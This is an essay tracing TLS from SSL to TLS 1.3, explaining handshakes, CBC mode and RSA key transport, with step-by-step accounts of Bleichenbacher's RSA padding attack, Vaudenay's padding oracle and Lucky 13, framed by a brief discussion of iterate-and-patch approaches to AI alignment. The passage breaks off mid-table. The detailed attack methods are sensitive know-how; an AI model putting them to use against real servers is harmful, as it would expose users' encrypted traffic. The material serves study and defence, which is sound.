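# From SSL to TLS 1.3: Repeated Repair Under Attack, and What It Shows About Iterating on AI Alignment

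## What TLS does and why its history matters to the alignment debate

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most traffic on the World Wide Web. A browser uses it to exchange data with a web server when the address begins with "https". Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, released the protocol in 1995 as Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, took it over in the mid-1990s and renamed it. Researchers have since broken TLS many times, and engineers have repeatedly repaired it. That record is relevant to the debate over whether developers can make AI systems safe by releasing them, watching what goes wrong and correcting it.

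### Security goals and the attacker

TLS gives two computers a secure channel over a network that neither controls. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, defines that channel by three properties. Authentication means that the client (the side that opens the connection, such as a browser) verifies the server's identity; checking the client's identity is optional. Confidentiality means that only the two endpoints can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can change the data in transit without being detected. A bank's customer needs all three, because even perfect encryption would not protect a password sent to a thief's server.

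The properties should hold against an attacker who has complete control of the network. Van der Merwe's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), describes an attacker who can capture, modify, delete and replay messages. Such an attacker can also inject their own messages. Whoever runs a café's wireless network, for example, is in roughly this position towards its customers.

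TLS does not hide the length of the data, although the endpoints can add padding to obscure it. It does not stop an attacker from cutting a connection or flooding a server with requests, and it does not protect data that an endpoint has decrypted and stored.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose a browser connects to a bank using TLS 1.2, the version published in 2008. The connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on algorithms, authenticate and derive keys.

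The browser's first message, the ClientHello, contains the newest TLS version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites. A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms the two sides agree to use for one connection. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) required every implementation to support the suite `TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA` unless an application's own standard specified otherwise. In this suite, RSA exchanges the secret and authenticates the server, the cipher AES encrypts the data with a 128-bit key in CBC mode, and the hash function SHA helps detect alterations.

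The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choice of version and cipher suite and its own random number. It also sends a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to the bank. A certificate authority is an organisation whose signature the browser already trusts.

The browser and server then establish a shared secret by one of the methods explained later. Each feeds this secret and the two random numbers into the same function and gets the same 48-byte master secret. Each side then computes the working keys from the master secret, with separate keys for each direction of traffic, so the working keys never cross the network.

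Up to this point the messages have travelled unencrypted, so an attacker could have edited them, for instance by removing the strong cipher suites from the browser's list. A downgrade attack makes two parties use a weaker version or algorithm than the best one they both support. To detect such tampering, each side ends the handshake with a Finished message, which contains a value computed from the master secret and a hash, or short digest, of the handshake messages so far. If the two sides have seen different messages, the values do not match and the connection ends. This defence is somewhat circular, because the keys that protect the negotiation also come from it. An attacker who can force the use of algorithms weak enough to break during the handshake can forge the Finished message as well.

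After the handshake establishes keys, TLS's record layer encrypts and authenticates the data. It splits the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes and protects each one separately. Each record has a sequence number that is included in its integrity check, so the receiver can detect missing, repeated or out-of-order records.

TLS 1.3 keeps this division of labour but rearranges the handshake. The client sends its contribution to the shared secret in its first message, which saves a network round trip before the browser can send its request. Both sides encrypt everything after the ServerHello, including the certificate.

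### Ciphers, CBC mode and MACs

Most attacks on the record layer exploited details of how it encrypts data. Older versions of TLS offered two kinds of cipher. One kind, the stream cipher, stretches a key into a long sequence of random-looking bytes called the keystream. RC4 is an example. The sender combines the keystream with the message using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two bits and yields 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies XOR again, which restores the message. The cipher's security depends on the keystream being indistinguishable from random bytes.

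A block cipher transforms a block of fixed size into another block of the same size. AES uses 128-bit blocks and the older Triple-DES uses 64-bit blocks, so longer messages require a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher repeatedly (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023, *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*). The simplest mode encrypts each block independently, but then identical message blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks, which reveals patterns in the message.

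Cipher block chaining, or CBC mode, avoids this by combining each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ XOR Cᵢ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the i-th block of plaintext (the readable message), Cᵢ the i-th block of ciphertext, and E encryption under the shared key. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting value C₀, the initialization vector. To decrypt, the receiver reverses the steps, with D for decryption:

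Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) XOR Cᵢ₋₁

Under the second formula, an attacker who flips one bit of Cᵢ₋₁ flips the same bit of Pᵢ and turns the block before it, Pᵢ₋₁, into gibberish. The attacker can therefore change the message in a controlled way without knowing the key. Engineers once assumed that the gibberish would reveal such tampering. Mouha and Dworkin call that assumption incorrect, citing a proof that no mode of this type can protect integrity by itself. They conclude that CBC needs a separate cryptographic check.

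In TLS, that check is a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum that shows whether a message was altered. Only someone with the MAC key can compute the right value for a new message.

For CBC cipher suites, the designers of SSL and TLS had the sender compute the MAC, then add padding to fill the last block, and then encrypt the whole. Dierks and Rescorla give an example with 8-byte blocks. A 61-byte message, a 20-byte MAC and one byte recording the padding length add up to 82 bytes. The next multiple of 8 is 88, so the sender adds 6 bytes of padding, each with the value 6. The order of these steps matters because the receiver has to decrypt the record, then read and remove the padding, before it can check the MAC, and the MAC does not cover the padding. The receiver therefore processes bytes that an attacker may have supplied before checking that they are genuine. Van der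 Merwe notes that this construction is not secure in general.

TLS 1.2 added an alternative, authenticated encryption, in which one algorithm provides confidentiality and integrity together. TLS 1.3 permits nothing else.

### Two ways to agree on a key

The record layer needs keys that only the two sides know, even if they have never communicated before. TLS 1.2 had two main ways to establish these keys, both based on public-key cryptography.

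The first is RSA key transport, which uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. The browser creates a 48-byte secret, made up of a two-byte version number and 46 random bytes. It encrypts the secret with the public key from the server's certificate and sends it to the server. A server that can decrypt the secret and complete the handshake shows that it holds the private key.

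The alternative is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Both sides contribute, and the secret itself never travels. With unrealistically small numbers it works like this:

1. Client and server agree openly on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
2. The client picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8.
3. The server picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17.
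4. The client raises 17 to the power 6 and the server raises 8 to the power 7. After division by 23 both get the remainder 12.

The two results agree because each is the remainder when 5 to the power 6 × 7 is divided by 23. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 17, and would have to work out one of the secret exponents. That is quick with a prime as small as 23, but no publicly known method for ordinary computers can do it in a practical time with well-chosen primes of 2,048 bits or more. Many connections now use a variant built on elliptic curves, which needs much smaller numbers.

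The exchange alone does not verify who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle can run one exchange with the client and another with the server, then read every message while passing it along. To prevent this, the server signs its part of the exchange with the private key for its certificate.

The two methods differ in what happens if somebody later steals the server's private key. Under RSA key transport, a thief who has recorded years of encrypted traffic can decrypt the secret sent at the start of each connection and use it to decrypt the rest. If client and server instead pick fresh Diffie–Hellman numbers for every connection and then delete them, the thief can use the stolen key to sign as the server but not to decrypt old recordings. This protection of earlier sessions against later theft of a long-term key is called forward secrecy. Without it, replacing the stolen key does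 not protect traffic the thief has already recorded.

TLS 1.3 removed RSA key transport, and all of its public-key exchanges have forward secrecy. Connections that rely only on a key from an earlier connection still lack it. TLS 1.3 also removed CBC mode. The one cipher suite that every TLS 1.2 implementation normally had to support used both RSA key transport and CBC mode.

### Versions, maintainers and users

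The protocol has had six published versions. Van der Merwe gives the dates for the first release and for TLS 1.0 to 1.2. SSL 3.0 dates from 1996, when David Wagner and Bruce Schneier published an analysis of it. Rescorla (2018), which has the same title as the current standard, first specified TLS 1.3 in August 2018. The July 2026 text is a minor update that keeps the version number.

| Version | Year | Publisher | Notable feature |
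|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | Netscape | First public release |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | Netscape | Last version named SSL |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | IETF | First version from the IETF |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | IETF | A new initialization vector for every CBC record |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | IETF | Authenticated encryption as an option |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018, revised 2026 | IETF | Authenticated encryption only; no RSA key transport |

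The IETF's TLS Working Group maintains the standard and settles changes by discussion and rough consensus, but it has no power to deploy them. Programmers implement the standard in software libraries such as OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS. Browser makers and server operators build those libraries into their products and decide which versions and cipher suites to leave enabled. A flaw can therefore be in the standard, in one library's code or in a single server's settings, and different people have to fix each kind.

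Repairs also spread slowly. A server that drops an old version loses visitors whose software supports nothing newer, so operators tend to keep old versions available. In 2018 van der Merwe found TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 all still in use, nineteen years after TLS 1.0 appeared. The IETF has since deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1, and Rescorla's 2026 revision forbids implementations from negotiating them.

### The question for AI alignment

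Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including very capable ones, to act as their developers and users intend. On the iterate-and-patch view, developers can achieve it by deploying AI systems, observing their faults and correcting them, much as engineers have made other technologies dependable. The argument is that real use exposes faults nobody predicted, and each correction improves the next system. The main objection concerns the first critical try, the first time an AI system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its alignment had failed. If it has failed at that point, nobody can study the fault and release a better version. Lessons from weaker systems help only as far as they carry over to the stronger one, and developers would find out whether they do when it was too late to correct a mistake.

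TLS looks like evidence both for and against the iterate-and-patch view of alignment. Its attackers were intelligent people who studied each repair and searched for a way round it, so it tests patching harder than a technology that fails only by accident. *Attacks on TLS* (Stebila, 2020) lists more than thirty attacks or families of attacks between 1996 and 2020, yet web commerce grew throughout those years and the protocol became much stronger. A sceptic can read the same list as more than thirty occasions on which a system already in use proved unsafe, and can add that the working group changed course for TLS 1.3 by asking researchers to attack the drafts before release. More fundamentally, the sceptic can argue that the failures of TLS were recoverable, since somebody noticed them, the harm was limited, and the defenders could still repair the system in time. The unresolved question is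 whether the repair of TLS supports iterating on alignment, or whether repair worked there only because the failures were recoverable.

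## 1994 to 2001: SSL, the first breaks and the first proofs

Netscape quickly fixed the earliest known flaws in SSL by releasing a corrected browser or a new version of the protocol. An attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998 was much harder to eliminate. The designers of TLS kept the vulnerable encryption format and told programmers how to hide its weakness. In 2023 researchers were still finding software that failed to hide it.

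### A protocol for online shops

In the mid-1990s companies began to take orders on the web as well as advertise there, and customers had to send their credit-card numbers across the internet. Goldberg and Wagner, in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, describe SSL as Netscape's answer to this problem. Netscape never published SSL 1.0. According to *The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications*, a text that circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1996, somebody broke it within ten minutes of its unveiling. Meyer and Schwenk, in *SoK: Lessons Learned From SSL/TLS Attacks*, date the introduction of SSL 2.0 to 1994, a year before its public release. Netscape built SSL into its browser, which was free and the most popular at the time, so the protocol soon edged out its competitors, including one from Microsoft.

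*Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1996) lists serious flaws in SSL 2.0 before turning to SSL 3.0. The worst was that the handshake did not end with a check that both sides had seen the same list of cipher suites, so an attacker could delete the strong ones unnoticed. Weak suites were widely available because American law restricted the export of strong cryptography.

SSL 2.0 also protected data poorly against tampering. Its export mode shortened the MAC key as well as the encryption key to 40 bits, and Wagner and Schneier considered the shorter MAC key unnecessary. The MAC covered a message's padding but not the field that gave the padding's length. An attacker might therefore increase the stated length, so that the receiver discarded the last bytes of the real message as padding. SSL 2.0 also had no authenticated signal for the end of a connection. An attacker could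 forge the ordinary network message that closes a connection, and the receiver could not tell a truncated message from a complete one.

### Predicting Netscape's keys

In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two doctoral students at Berkeley, showed that they could decrypt Netscape's traffic without exploiting any of these flaws. SSL derives its keys from random numbers, which a browser gets from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can reproduce the sequence.

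Netscape would not disclose how its browser chose the seed, so Goldberg and Wagner worked it out from the compiled program. On Unix, version 1.1 of the browser used only the time of day, its own process ID (the number the operating system uses to identify a running program) and the process ID of the program that had started it.

An attacker with an account on the same computer could look up both process IDs with a standard command and get the time to the nearest second from software that records network traffic. Only the microseconds remained unknown, which left a million possible seeds. The browser also used the same generator to produce a "challenge" value, which it sent unencrypted at the start of each connection. The attacker could compute the challenge and the secret key from each candidate seed until the challenge matched the recorded one, which meant the key was also correct. Testing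 all million candidates took about 25 seconds on a workstation of the time.

An attacker elsewhere on the network did not know the process IDs, but the key still contained at most 47 unknown bits, not the 128 that the product advertised. Process IDs were also easy to guess. Some mail programs, for example, included recent ones in message headers. Goldberg and Wagner estimated that a remote attacker could break the encryption in minutes.

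Netscape soon released a browser with a less predictable seed. May (1995), in *Re: netscape's response*, quotes a message in which Jeff Weinstein, who had taken over Netscape's security library, admitted that he had not thought to examine the seed code. Goldberg and Wagner blamed the lack of outside review. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA technology, told them that he had offered to check Netscape's security before the first release and that Netscape had declined. After the break, Netscape published the source code of its patch, but not of its other security-critical modules. Even a perfect review of the SSL specification would have missed the flaw, which was in the browser's code.

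### SSL 3.0 and its first reviewers

*SSL 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1996) substantially redesigned the protocol. Its Finished messages cover the list of cipher suites, so an attacker can no longer edit the list unnoticed. It uses MAC keys of at least 128 bits, even in export mode, and an early form of HMAC, which builds a MAC from a hash function and has some mathematical evidence for its security. An authenticated closing message lets the receiver detect truncation. SSL 3.0 also added Diffie–Hellman exchanges, which made forward secrecy an option.

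Servers and browsers still had to support SSL 2.0 for a time, so an attacker could bypass the new Finished check by rewriting a browser's SSL 3.0 greeting to look like an SSL 2.0 greeting. Paul Kocher, one of the designers, found a way to prevent this. When a browser that supports SSL 3.0 ends up using SSL 2.0, it puts a fixed pattern into the normally random padding around its RSA-encrypted secret. An attacker cannot remove the pattern without decrypting the secret, and a server that supports SSL 3.0 rejects the connection if it finds the pattern.

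Wagner and Schneier judged the new version a considerable improvement but found several ways to attack it. One exploited the ChangeCipherSpec message, which each side sends to announce that it is switching to the new keys. The Finished check did not cover this message. If the two sides had chosen a cipher suite with a MAC but no encryption, an attacker could delete the ChangeCipherSpec messages and strip the MACs from the messages that followed. Neither side would have switched protection on, so both would accept forged data. Netscape's reference code lacked the check needed to prevent this, and a Netscape programmer added it after hearing of the attack.

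Their other main attack mixed two cipher suites. In some suites the server signs temporary key-exchange values for the browser, but in SSL 3.0 the signature does not cover the type of key exchange. An attacker can therefore alter the greetings so that the server uses Diffie–Hellman while the browser expects a temporary RSA key. The server signs a prime p and a base g. A carelessly written browser accepts them as an RSA modulus and exponent and encrypts its secret k by computing k^g mod p. RSA is secure only if the attacker does not know the prime factors of the modulus. Here the modulus is itself prime, so anyone can efficiently reverse the calculation and recover k. The attacker can then forge the Finished messages.

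Wagner and Schneier drew the general rule that a protocol should "authenticate what was meant, not what was said", so a signature should cover everything the receiver needs to interpret the signed values. They noted that a browser could avoid this attack by carefully checking the lengths of the values, as Netscape's reference code did. The signature kept its limited scope through TLS 1.2. Meyer and Schwenk report that other researchers later adapted the attack to elliptic-curve key exchange, although the required computation was still infeasible.

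The review missed two weaknesses that turned out to matter more than those it found. Wagner and Schneier discussed an attack on IPsec, another encryption protocol, in which an attacker guesses the last byte of a message and learns from the receiver's reaction whether the guess was right. They saw no obvious equivalent for SSL but conceded that a modified version might work. Serge Vaudenay described a related attack on CBC padding in 2002. Wagner and Schneier also discussed the padding around the RSA-encrypted secret, but only as a place for Kocher's pattern. Bleichenbacher's attack exploited that padding two years after the review.

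### Searching and proving by machine

Wagner and Schneier had worked by reading the specification. Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern (1998), in *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0*, used Murphi, a program that explores every possible sequence of actions in a small model of a system. Their model included an intruder who could intercept messages, take them apart and send new ones built from the pieces.

They rebuilt SSL in stages to find out why each part was there. In the simplest protocol, the server sent its public key without a certificate, and a search with Murphi showed that an intruder could substitute another key. They added certificates and searched again. In later searches, the intruder could impersonate a client, edit the cipher suites or replay an old session, and each time the researchers added the part of SSL 3.0 that prevented the attack.

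This process exposed an error in the SSL 3.0 specification, which let each side send data immediately after its own Finished message, without waiting for the other's. An intruder could force the use of weak encryption, hold back the Finished messages that would reveal the change, and use the delay to break the encryption. The attack required both sides to support very weak public-key encryption, and the researchers knew of no implementation that did. They also found that an intruder could push two SSL 3.0 parties back to SSL 2.0 when they resumed an earlier session, because the client then sends no new secret that could carry a warning.

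The largest model they checked had two clients and one server. Murphi explored 193,000 states in just under eight hours and found no further errors. A search of this kind can miss an attack that needs more participants. The researchers also stated a more fundamental limit, which was that their model treated every key and secret as indivisible, so the intruder could not learn part of a secret or exploit the mathematics of a cipher.

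TLS 1.0, which the IETF published in 1999, corrected several of these faults. It required a ChangeCipherSpec message before Finished and required each side to check the other's Finished message before sending data. It also adopted the standard form of HMAC and a new function for deriving keys. Otherwise it closely resembled SSL 3.0.

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, then set out to prove that TLS was secure. In *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (1999), he modelled the protocol as the set of all sequences of events that its rules allow. Anyone can take part in any number of sessions, and a spy controls the network and some of the participants. To prove a property, Paulson showed that it holds before anything happens and that no rule can break it, so it must hold after any number of steps. He checked the reasoning with Isabelle, a program that helps construct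 and check proofs. Unlike the analysis by Mitchell and colleagues, this method did not limit the number of participants.

Paulson proved that if client and server are both honest, the spy never learns the master secret of their session. He also proved that each side can rely on the other's Finished message, though the server must have authenticated the client to know who it is. Resumed sessions remain secure even if the spy has obtained session keys from earlier ones. The work took six weeks, two of which he spent extracting the basic message exchange from the specification because he could not find a simple description of it. Mitchell and colleagues had met a similar difficulty because the SSL 3.0 document contained no precise list of the properties the protocol should have.

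The proof covered a much simplified TLS. Paulson left out Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the record layer, and he assumed that the only thing anyone can do with an encrypted message is decrypt it with the right key. He also left out error messages, reasoning that the two sides can abandon a bad session. He stated these choices openly and warned readers to study them before drawing conclusions. Bleichenbacher's attack, published the year before, relied on error messages and on an attacker's ability to alter an RSA ciphertext in useful ways without the key. Paulson's theorems were correct, but that attack could not occur in the protocol he modelled.

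### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA key transport

The attack works on connections that use RSA key transport. Before encrypting its 48-byte secret, the browser pads it to the length of the key in the format of PKCS #1 version 1.5, a standard from RSA Data Security. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, gives the layout, in which numbers such as 02 stand for single bytes:

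00 | 02 | at least 8 random non-zero bytes | 00 | secret

With a 1,024-bit key the whole block is 128 bytes, so a 48-byte secret needs 77 bytes of random padding. The browser treats the block as a number m and encrypts it as c = m^e mod n, the remainder when m^e is divided by n. The numbers n and e form the server's public key. The server recovers m with its private key and checks the format. If the format was wrong, an SSL 3.0 server sent an error message and closed the connection.

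That error message is an oracle, an observable reaction that answers an attacker's question about secret data. Suppose an attacker has recorded c from somebody else's connection. The attacker chooses a number s, computes

c′ = c · s^e mod n

and sends c′ to the server as the secret for a new connection. Because c · s^e equals (m · s)^e mod n, the server decrypts c′ to m · s mod n. The attacker has multiplied the hidden number by s without knowing it. The result usually looks like random bytes and the server reports an error, but occasionally it happens to have the right format. The attacker cannot complete the handshake in either case, but the server's reaction arrives before that matters.

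A favourable reply shows that the first two bytes of m · s mod n are 00 and 02. If k is the length of the key in bytes and B = 2^(8(k−2)), this means that

2B ≤ m · s mod n < 3B

Taking a remainder subtracts some whole multiple of n, so for some whole number r

(2B + rn) / s ≤ m < (3B + rn) / s

Each possible r gives a narrow range in which m might lie. The browser padded m correctly, so the attacker already knows that m is between 2B and 3B and can discard every range that does not overlap this interval. Each new favourable reply eliminates more candidates.

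As a small example of the narrowing, let n be 3,233 and B be 100, so a number counts as correctly padded if it is from 200 to 299. The hidden number m is 251, but the attacker knows only that it is in this range.

1. The attacker tries s = 11, 12 and 13, and the server reports an error each time. It accepts s = 14.
2. The product 14m must therefore leave a remainder between 200 and 299 when divided by 3,233. Since 14m is between 2,800 and 4,186, it can only be between 3,433 and 3,532. Dividing by 14 shows that m is between 246 and 252.
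3. The attacker now tries only those multipliers that could succeed for a number in the new range. Seven fail, and then the server accepts s = 91. By the same reasoning 91m is between 22,831 and 22,930, and the only whole number that fits is 251.

Twelve queries were enough here, but with a real key favourable replies are much rarer at first. Bleichenbacher assumed that about one random number in 364,000 has the right format, and his estimate allows for three searches at that rate. The first search is unnecessary for a recorded SSL secret, which is already in the right format. Once a single range remains, the attacker can choose multipliers that succeed after about eleven attempts on average. Each success roughly halves the range, so working through all 1,024 bits adds only about 11,000 queries. The total is roughly 2^20, or a little over a million.

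Bleichenbacher tested the method with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys against an oracle he had written, and needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries. He also reported that the programmer Hal Finney had checked three SSL servers. The first examined only the padding format. The second also checked the length and version number, but it was still vulnerable because it sent different error messages for different faults. The third did not leak any information.

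The attack reveals the secret of one recorded connection, not the server's private key, although an attacker can use the same oracle to forge the server's signature. It needs a server that will automatically answer a very large number of queries, so RSA's notice on the attack, *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), lists SSL servers among the affected products but not secure email. Decryption depends on the server's replies, so correcting the server also protects existing recordings that an attacker has not yet decrypted, which made this failure easier to recover from than the theft of a private key.

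### A patch that had to work everywhere

Under TLS 1.0, a server that finds the padding wrong should conceal this by substituting a random secret and carrying on. The handshake then fails at the end whether or not the padding was right, because in either case the attacker does not know the secret and cannot compute a valid Finished message. If the server behaves identically in both cases, the attacker cannot tell whether the padding was right.

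Bleichenbacher had recommended replacing the padding format. Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP), which PKCS #1 had adopted in its second version, is designed so that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing its contents. The attacker's multiplied ciphertexts would then almost never pass the check. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, note that successive TLS standards acknowledged that OAEP was more secure but kept the old format for compatibility. A server that accepted only OAEP could not have used RSA key transport with existing browsers. OAEP might not have ended the problem, since James Manger showed in 2001 that careless implementations of it can also leak enough for an attack.

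The chosen countermeasure required every programmer to remove every observable difference, and new differences kept appearing. Browsers include a version number in the encrypted secret to prevent downgrades, and in 2003 Vlastimil Klíma, Ondrej Pokorný and Tomáš Rosa used the server's check of that number as an oracle. TLS 1.0 was unclear about what a server should do when the number was wrong, and some servers sent a distinctive error. Response times could also leak information, because a server that generated the random secret only after finding bad padding took slightly longer to respond. TLS 1.1 and 1.2 expanded the instructions to deal with such cases, and TLS 1.2 offered two alternative procedures with several variations.

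Meanwhile the attack became more efficient. According to Böck and colleagues, an improved algorithm from 2012 needed about 10,000 queries on average against servers whose responses revealed the most, though 18 million against those whose responses revealed the least. Researchers found vulnerable code in Java's TLS implementation and, in 2015, in MatrixSSL, a library for small devices. DROWN, published in 2016, applied the same idea to servers that still supported SSL 2.0.

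In 2017 Böck and colleagues carried out the first large survey of public servers. Their scanner sent each server five versions of the encrypted secret, one correct and the others with faults such as a wrong opening byte or version number, and compared the responses. It also ran the test without the messages that normally follow the secret. Some servers sent different errors, as in 1998. Others differed in whether they reset the connection, let it time out or sent the same error twice.

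The researchers found vulnerabilities in 27 of the 100 most popular web domains and in products from nine vendors and open-source projects. To demonstrate the danger, they signed a message with the private key of Facebook's web certificate. Facebook issued a fix within a week, but the researchers could still tell errors apart by withholding the later messages, so the company had to fix its servers again. Cisco declined to repair a line of devices that it had stopped selling in 2013. An attacker could also use such a device to attack a correctly built server that has the same RSA key.

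Böck and colleagues concluded that the TLS designers should have abandoned the old padding format in 1998 instead of adding increasingly complicated instructions for handling it. But they found that only 2.8 per cent of the million most popular domains were vulnerable. They attributed this mainly to the fact that OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, had implemented those instructions correctly.

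But their survey did not test for timing differences. Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, used more rigorous statistics to separate small delays from network noise, and successfully attacked several implementations by timing alone. iTnews reported in *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack* that the affected software included OpenSSL. Programmers had issued patches between 2020 and 2023, but Kario found that NSS, the library from the makers of Firefox, was still vulnerable after its patch.

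## 2002 to 2015: attacks on the encryption of data, from padding oracles to BEAST, POODLE and RC4

Bleichenbacher's attack targeted the handshake. From 2002 on, researchers found similar leaks in the record layer, which protects the data itself. TLS 1.0 offered only CBC mode and the stream cipher RC4 for encrypting data, and both had exploitable weaknesses. In 2011 an attack on CBC mode led many server operators to switch to RC4. Less than two years later, researchers showed how to recover secrets from RC4 traffic.

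### The order of MAC, padding and encryption

A TLS sender using CBC mode computes the MAC, adds padding and then encrypts everything. IPsec encrypts first and computes the MAC over the ciphertext. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, encrypts the message and separately computes a MAC of the unencrypted text. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) compared the three and found that only IPsec's order is safe with every secure cipher and every secure MAC.

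To show how TLS's order can fail, Krawczyk invented a cipher that writes each 0 bit as 00 and each 1 bit as either 01 or 10, chosen at random, then hides the result under a perfectly random keystream. An eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext, but an attacker who can alter it and see whether the receiver accepts the message can learn a bit by flipping both bits of its pair. If the bit is 1, the flip turns 01 into 10 or 10 into 01, which still means 1, so the MAC check succeeds. If the bit is 0, the pair becomes 11, which has no meaning, and the receiver rejects the message.

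Krawczyk also proved that TLS's order is safe with CBC mode or a stream cipher, and concluded that existing implementations were safe. He warned that a small change to the encryption step could invalidate the result. In *Authenticated Encryption in TLS* (2013), Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer at Royal Holloway, University of London, identified two gaps between the proof and the protocol, each of which led to an attack. Krawczyk had assumed a random initialization vector for each message, but TLS 1.0 used predictable ones. He also had not dealt with padding, and TLS 1.0 added padding that the MAC did not cover.

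### Vaudenay's padding oracle

The first attack in this period targeted the padding. TLS requires every padding byte to have the same value, and the receiver reads the last one to find out how many others to remove. In hexadecimal, the shortest valid paddings are 00, then 01 01, then 02 02 02. A TLS 1.0 server reported a decryption failure if the padding was invalid, and a bad MAC if the padding was valid but the MAC was wrong. Serge Vaudenay of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne realised that the difference between these two errors was enough to decrypt a message.

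Suppose an attacker has recorded a ciphertext block Cᵢ and the block before it, Cᵢ₋₁, and wants the plaintext Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) XOR Cᵢ₋₁. The method in Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, works from the last byte backwards:

1. The attacker makes up a block R and sends the server a record that ends with R followed by Cᵢ. The server decrypts the final block to D(Cᵢ) XOR R.
2. This usually does not end in valid padding, so the server reports a padding error. The attacker tries other values for the last byte of R. One of the 256 possible values makes the decrypted block end in 00, which is valid padding. The server then goes on to check the MAC and reports a MAC error instead.
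3. The attacker now knows that the last byte of D(Cᵢ) XOR R is 00, so D(Cᵢ) and R have the same last byte. Combining that byte with the last byte of Cᵢ₋₁ gives the last byte of the plaintext. If R ended in 3C and Cᵢ₋₁ ends in 5A, the plaintext byte is 66, the code for the letter "f".
4. For the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of R so that the decrypted block ends in 01, then varies the second-last byte until the server accepts 01 01 as padding. The same procedure recovers the rest of the block.

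In step 2 the attacker occasionally produces a longer valid padding, such as 01 01, by accident. They can detect this by changing the second-last byte of R and asking again. Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, so an 8-byte block takes about 1,024.

Two features of TLS made the attack harder. A server that found an error closed the connection and discarded the keys, so the attacker got only one attempt per connection. TLS also encrypted its error messages, so the attacker could not read which error the server had sent. Vaudenay considered the attack impractical against TLS because errors closed the connection, but WTLS, a version for early mobile phones, sent its errors unencrypted and seldom closed the connection.

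Vaudenay recommended padding the message before authenticating and encrypting it. Black and Urtubia (2002) used his result in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* to argue for authenticated encryption. TLS kept its order of operations, and programmers instead changed their software to send the same error message for invalid padding and for a failed authentication check.

A year later Vaudenay, Canvel, Hiltgen and a fourth researcher overcame both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. They measured how long the server took to reply. The server computed the MAC only if the padding was good, so it rejected bad padding sooner. The researchers made the forged messages as long as TLS allowed, which lengthened the MAC computation. On their local network the server took 21.6 milliseconds on average to reject bad padding and 23.6 milliseconds to reject a bad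 MAC.

The researchers targeted an email password because they needed many attempts at the same secret. Microsoft's Outlook Express logged in separately for each mail folder every few minutes and sent the password each time. It detected the failed connections but kept reconnecting. The researchers calculated that 166 connections would give an even chance of finding a password that was an eight-letter dictionary word. That took about half an hour with the program set to check for mail every minute.

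### Lucky 13 and the gap that TLS 1.1 left open

The obvious repair was to compute a MAC whether or not the padding was valid. But the receiver needs the padding length to find where the message ends and the MAC begins, and invalid padding does not reveal it. TLS 1.1, published in 2006, recommended proceeding as if there were no padding. According to the standard, the computation time would still vary slightly with the length of the message, but this difference was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". TLS 1.2 repeated the advice.

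In 2013 Paterson and his doctoral student Nadhem AlFardan exploited the difference. Their attack, described in *Lucky Thirteen*, depends on how the MAC handles messages of different lengths. HMAC hashes its input in 64-byte chunks, and the hash function adds at least 9 bytes to the end. A message of up to 55 bytes therefore fits into one chunk, but a message of 56 bytes needs two. Including HMAC's fixed steps, the receiver runs the core of the hash function four times for the shorter message and five times for the longer one.

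The attacker sends a record that decrypts to 64 bytes and ends with the target block, altered as in Vaudenay's method. With a 20-byte MAC, there are three possible outcomes. The attack is named after the 13 bytes of header information that TLS includes in the MAC computation.

| End of the decrypted record | Padding removed | Length of the MAC's input | Runs of the hash core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 byte | 13 + 43 = 56 bytes | 5 |
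| 01 01, or longer valid padding | 2 bytes or more | At most 13 + 42 = 55 bytes | 4 |
| Anything else | None | 13 + 44 = 57 bytes | 5 |

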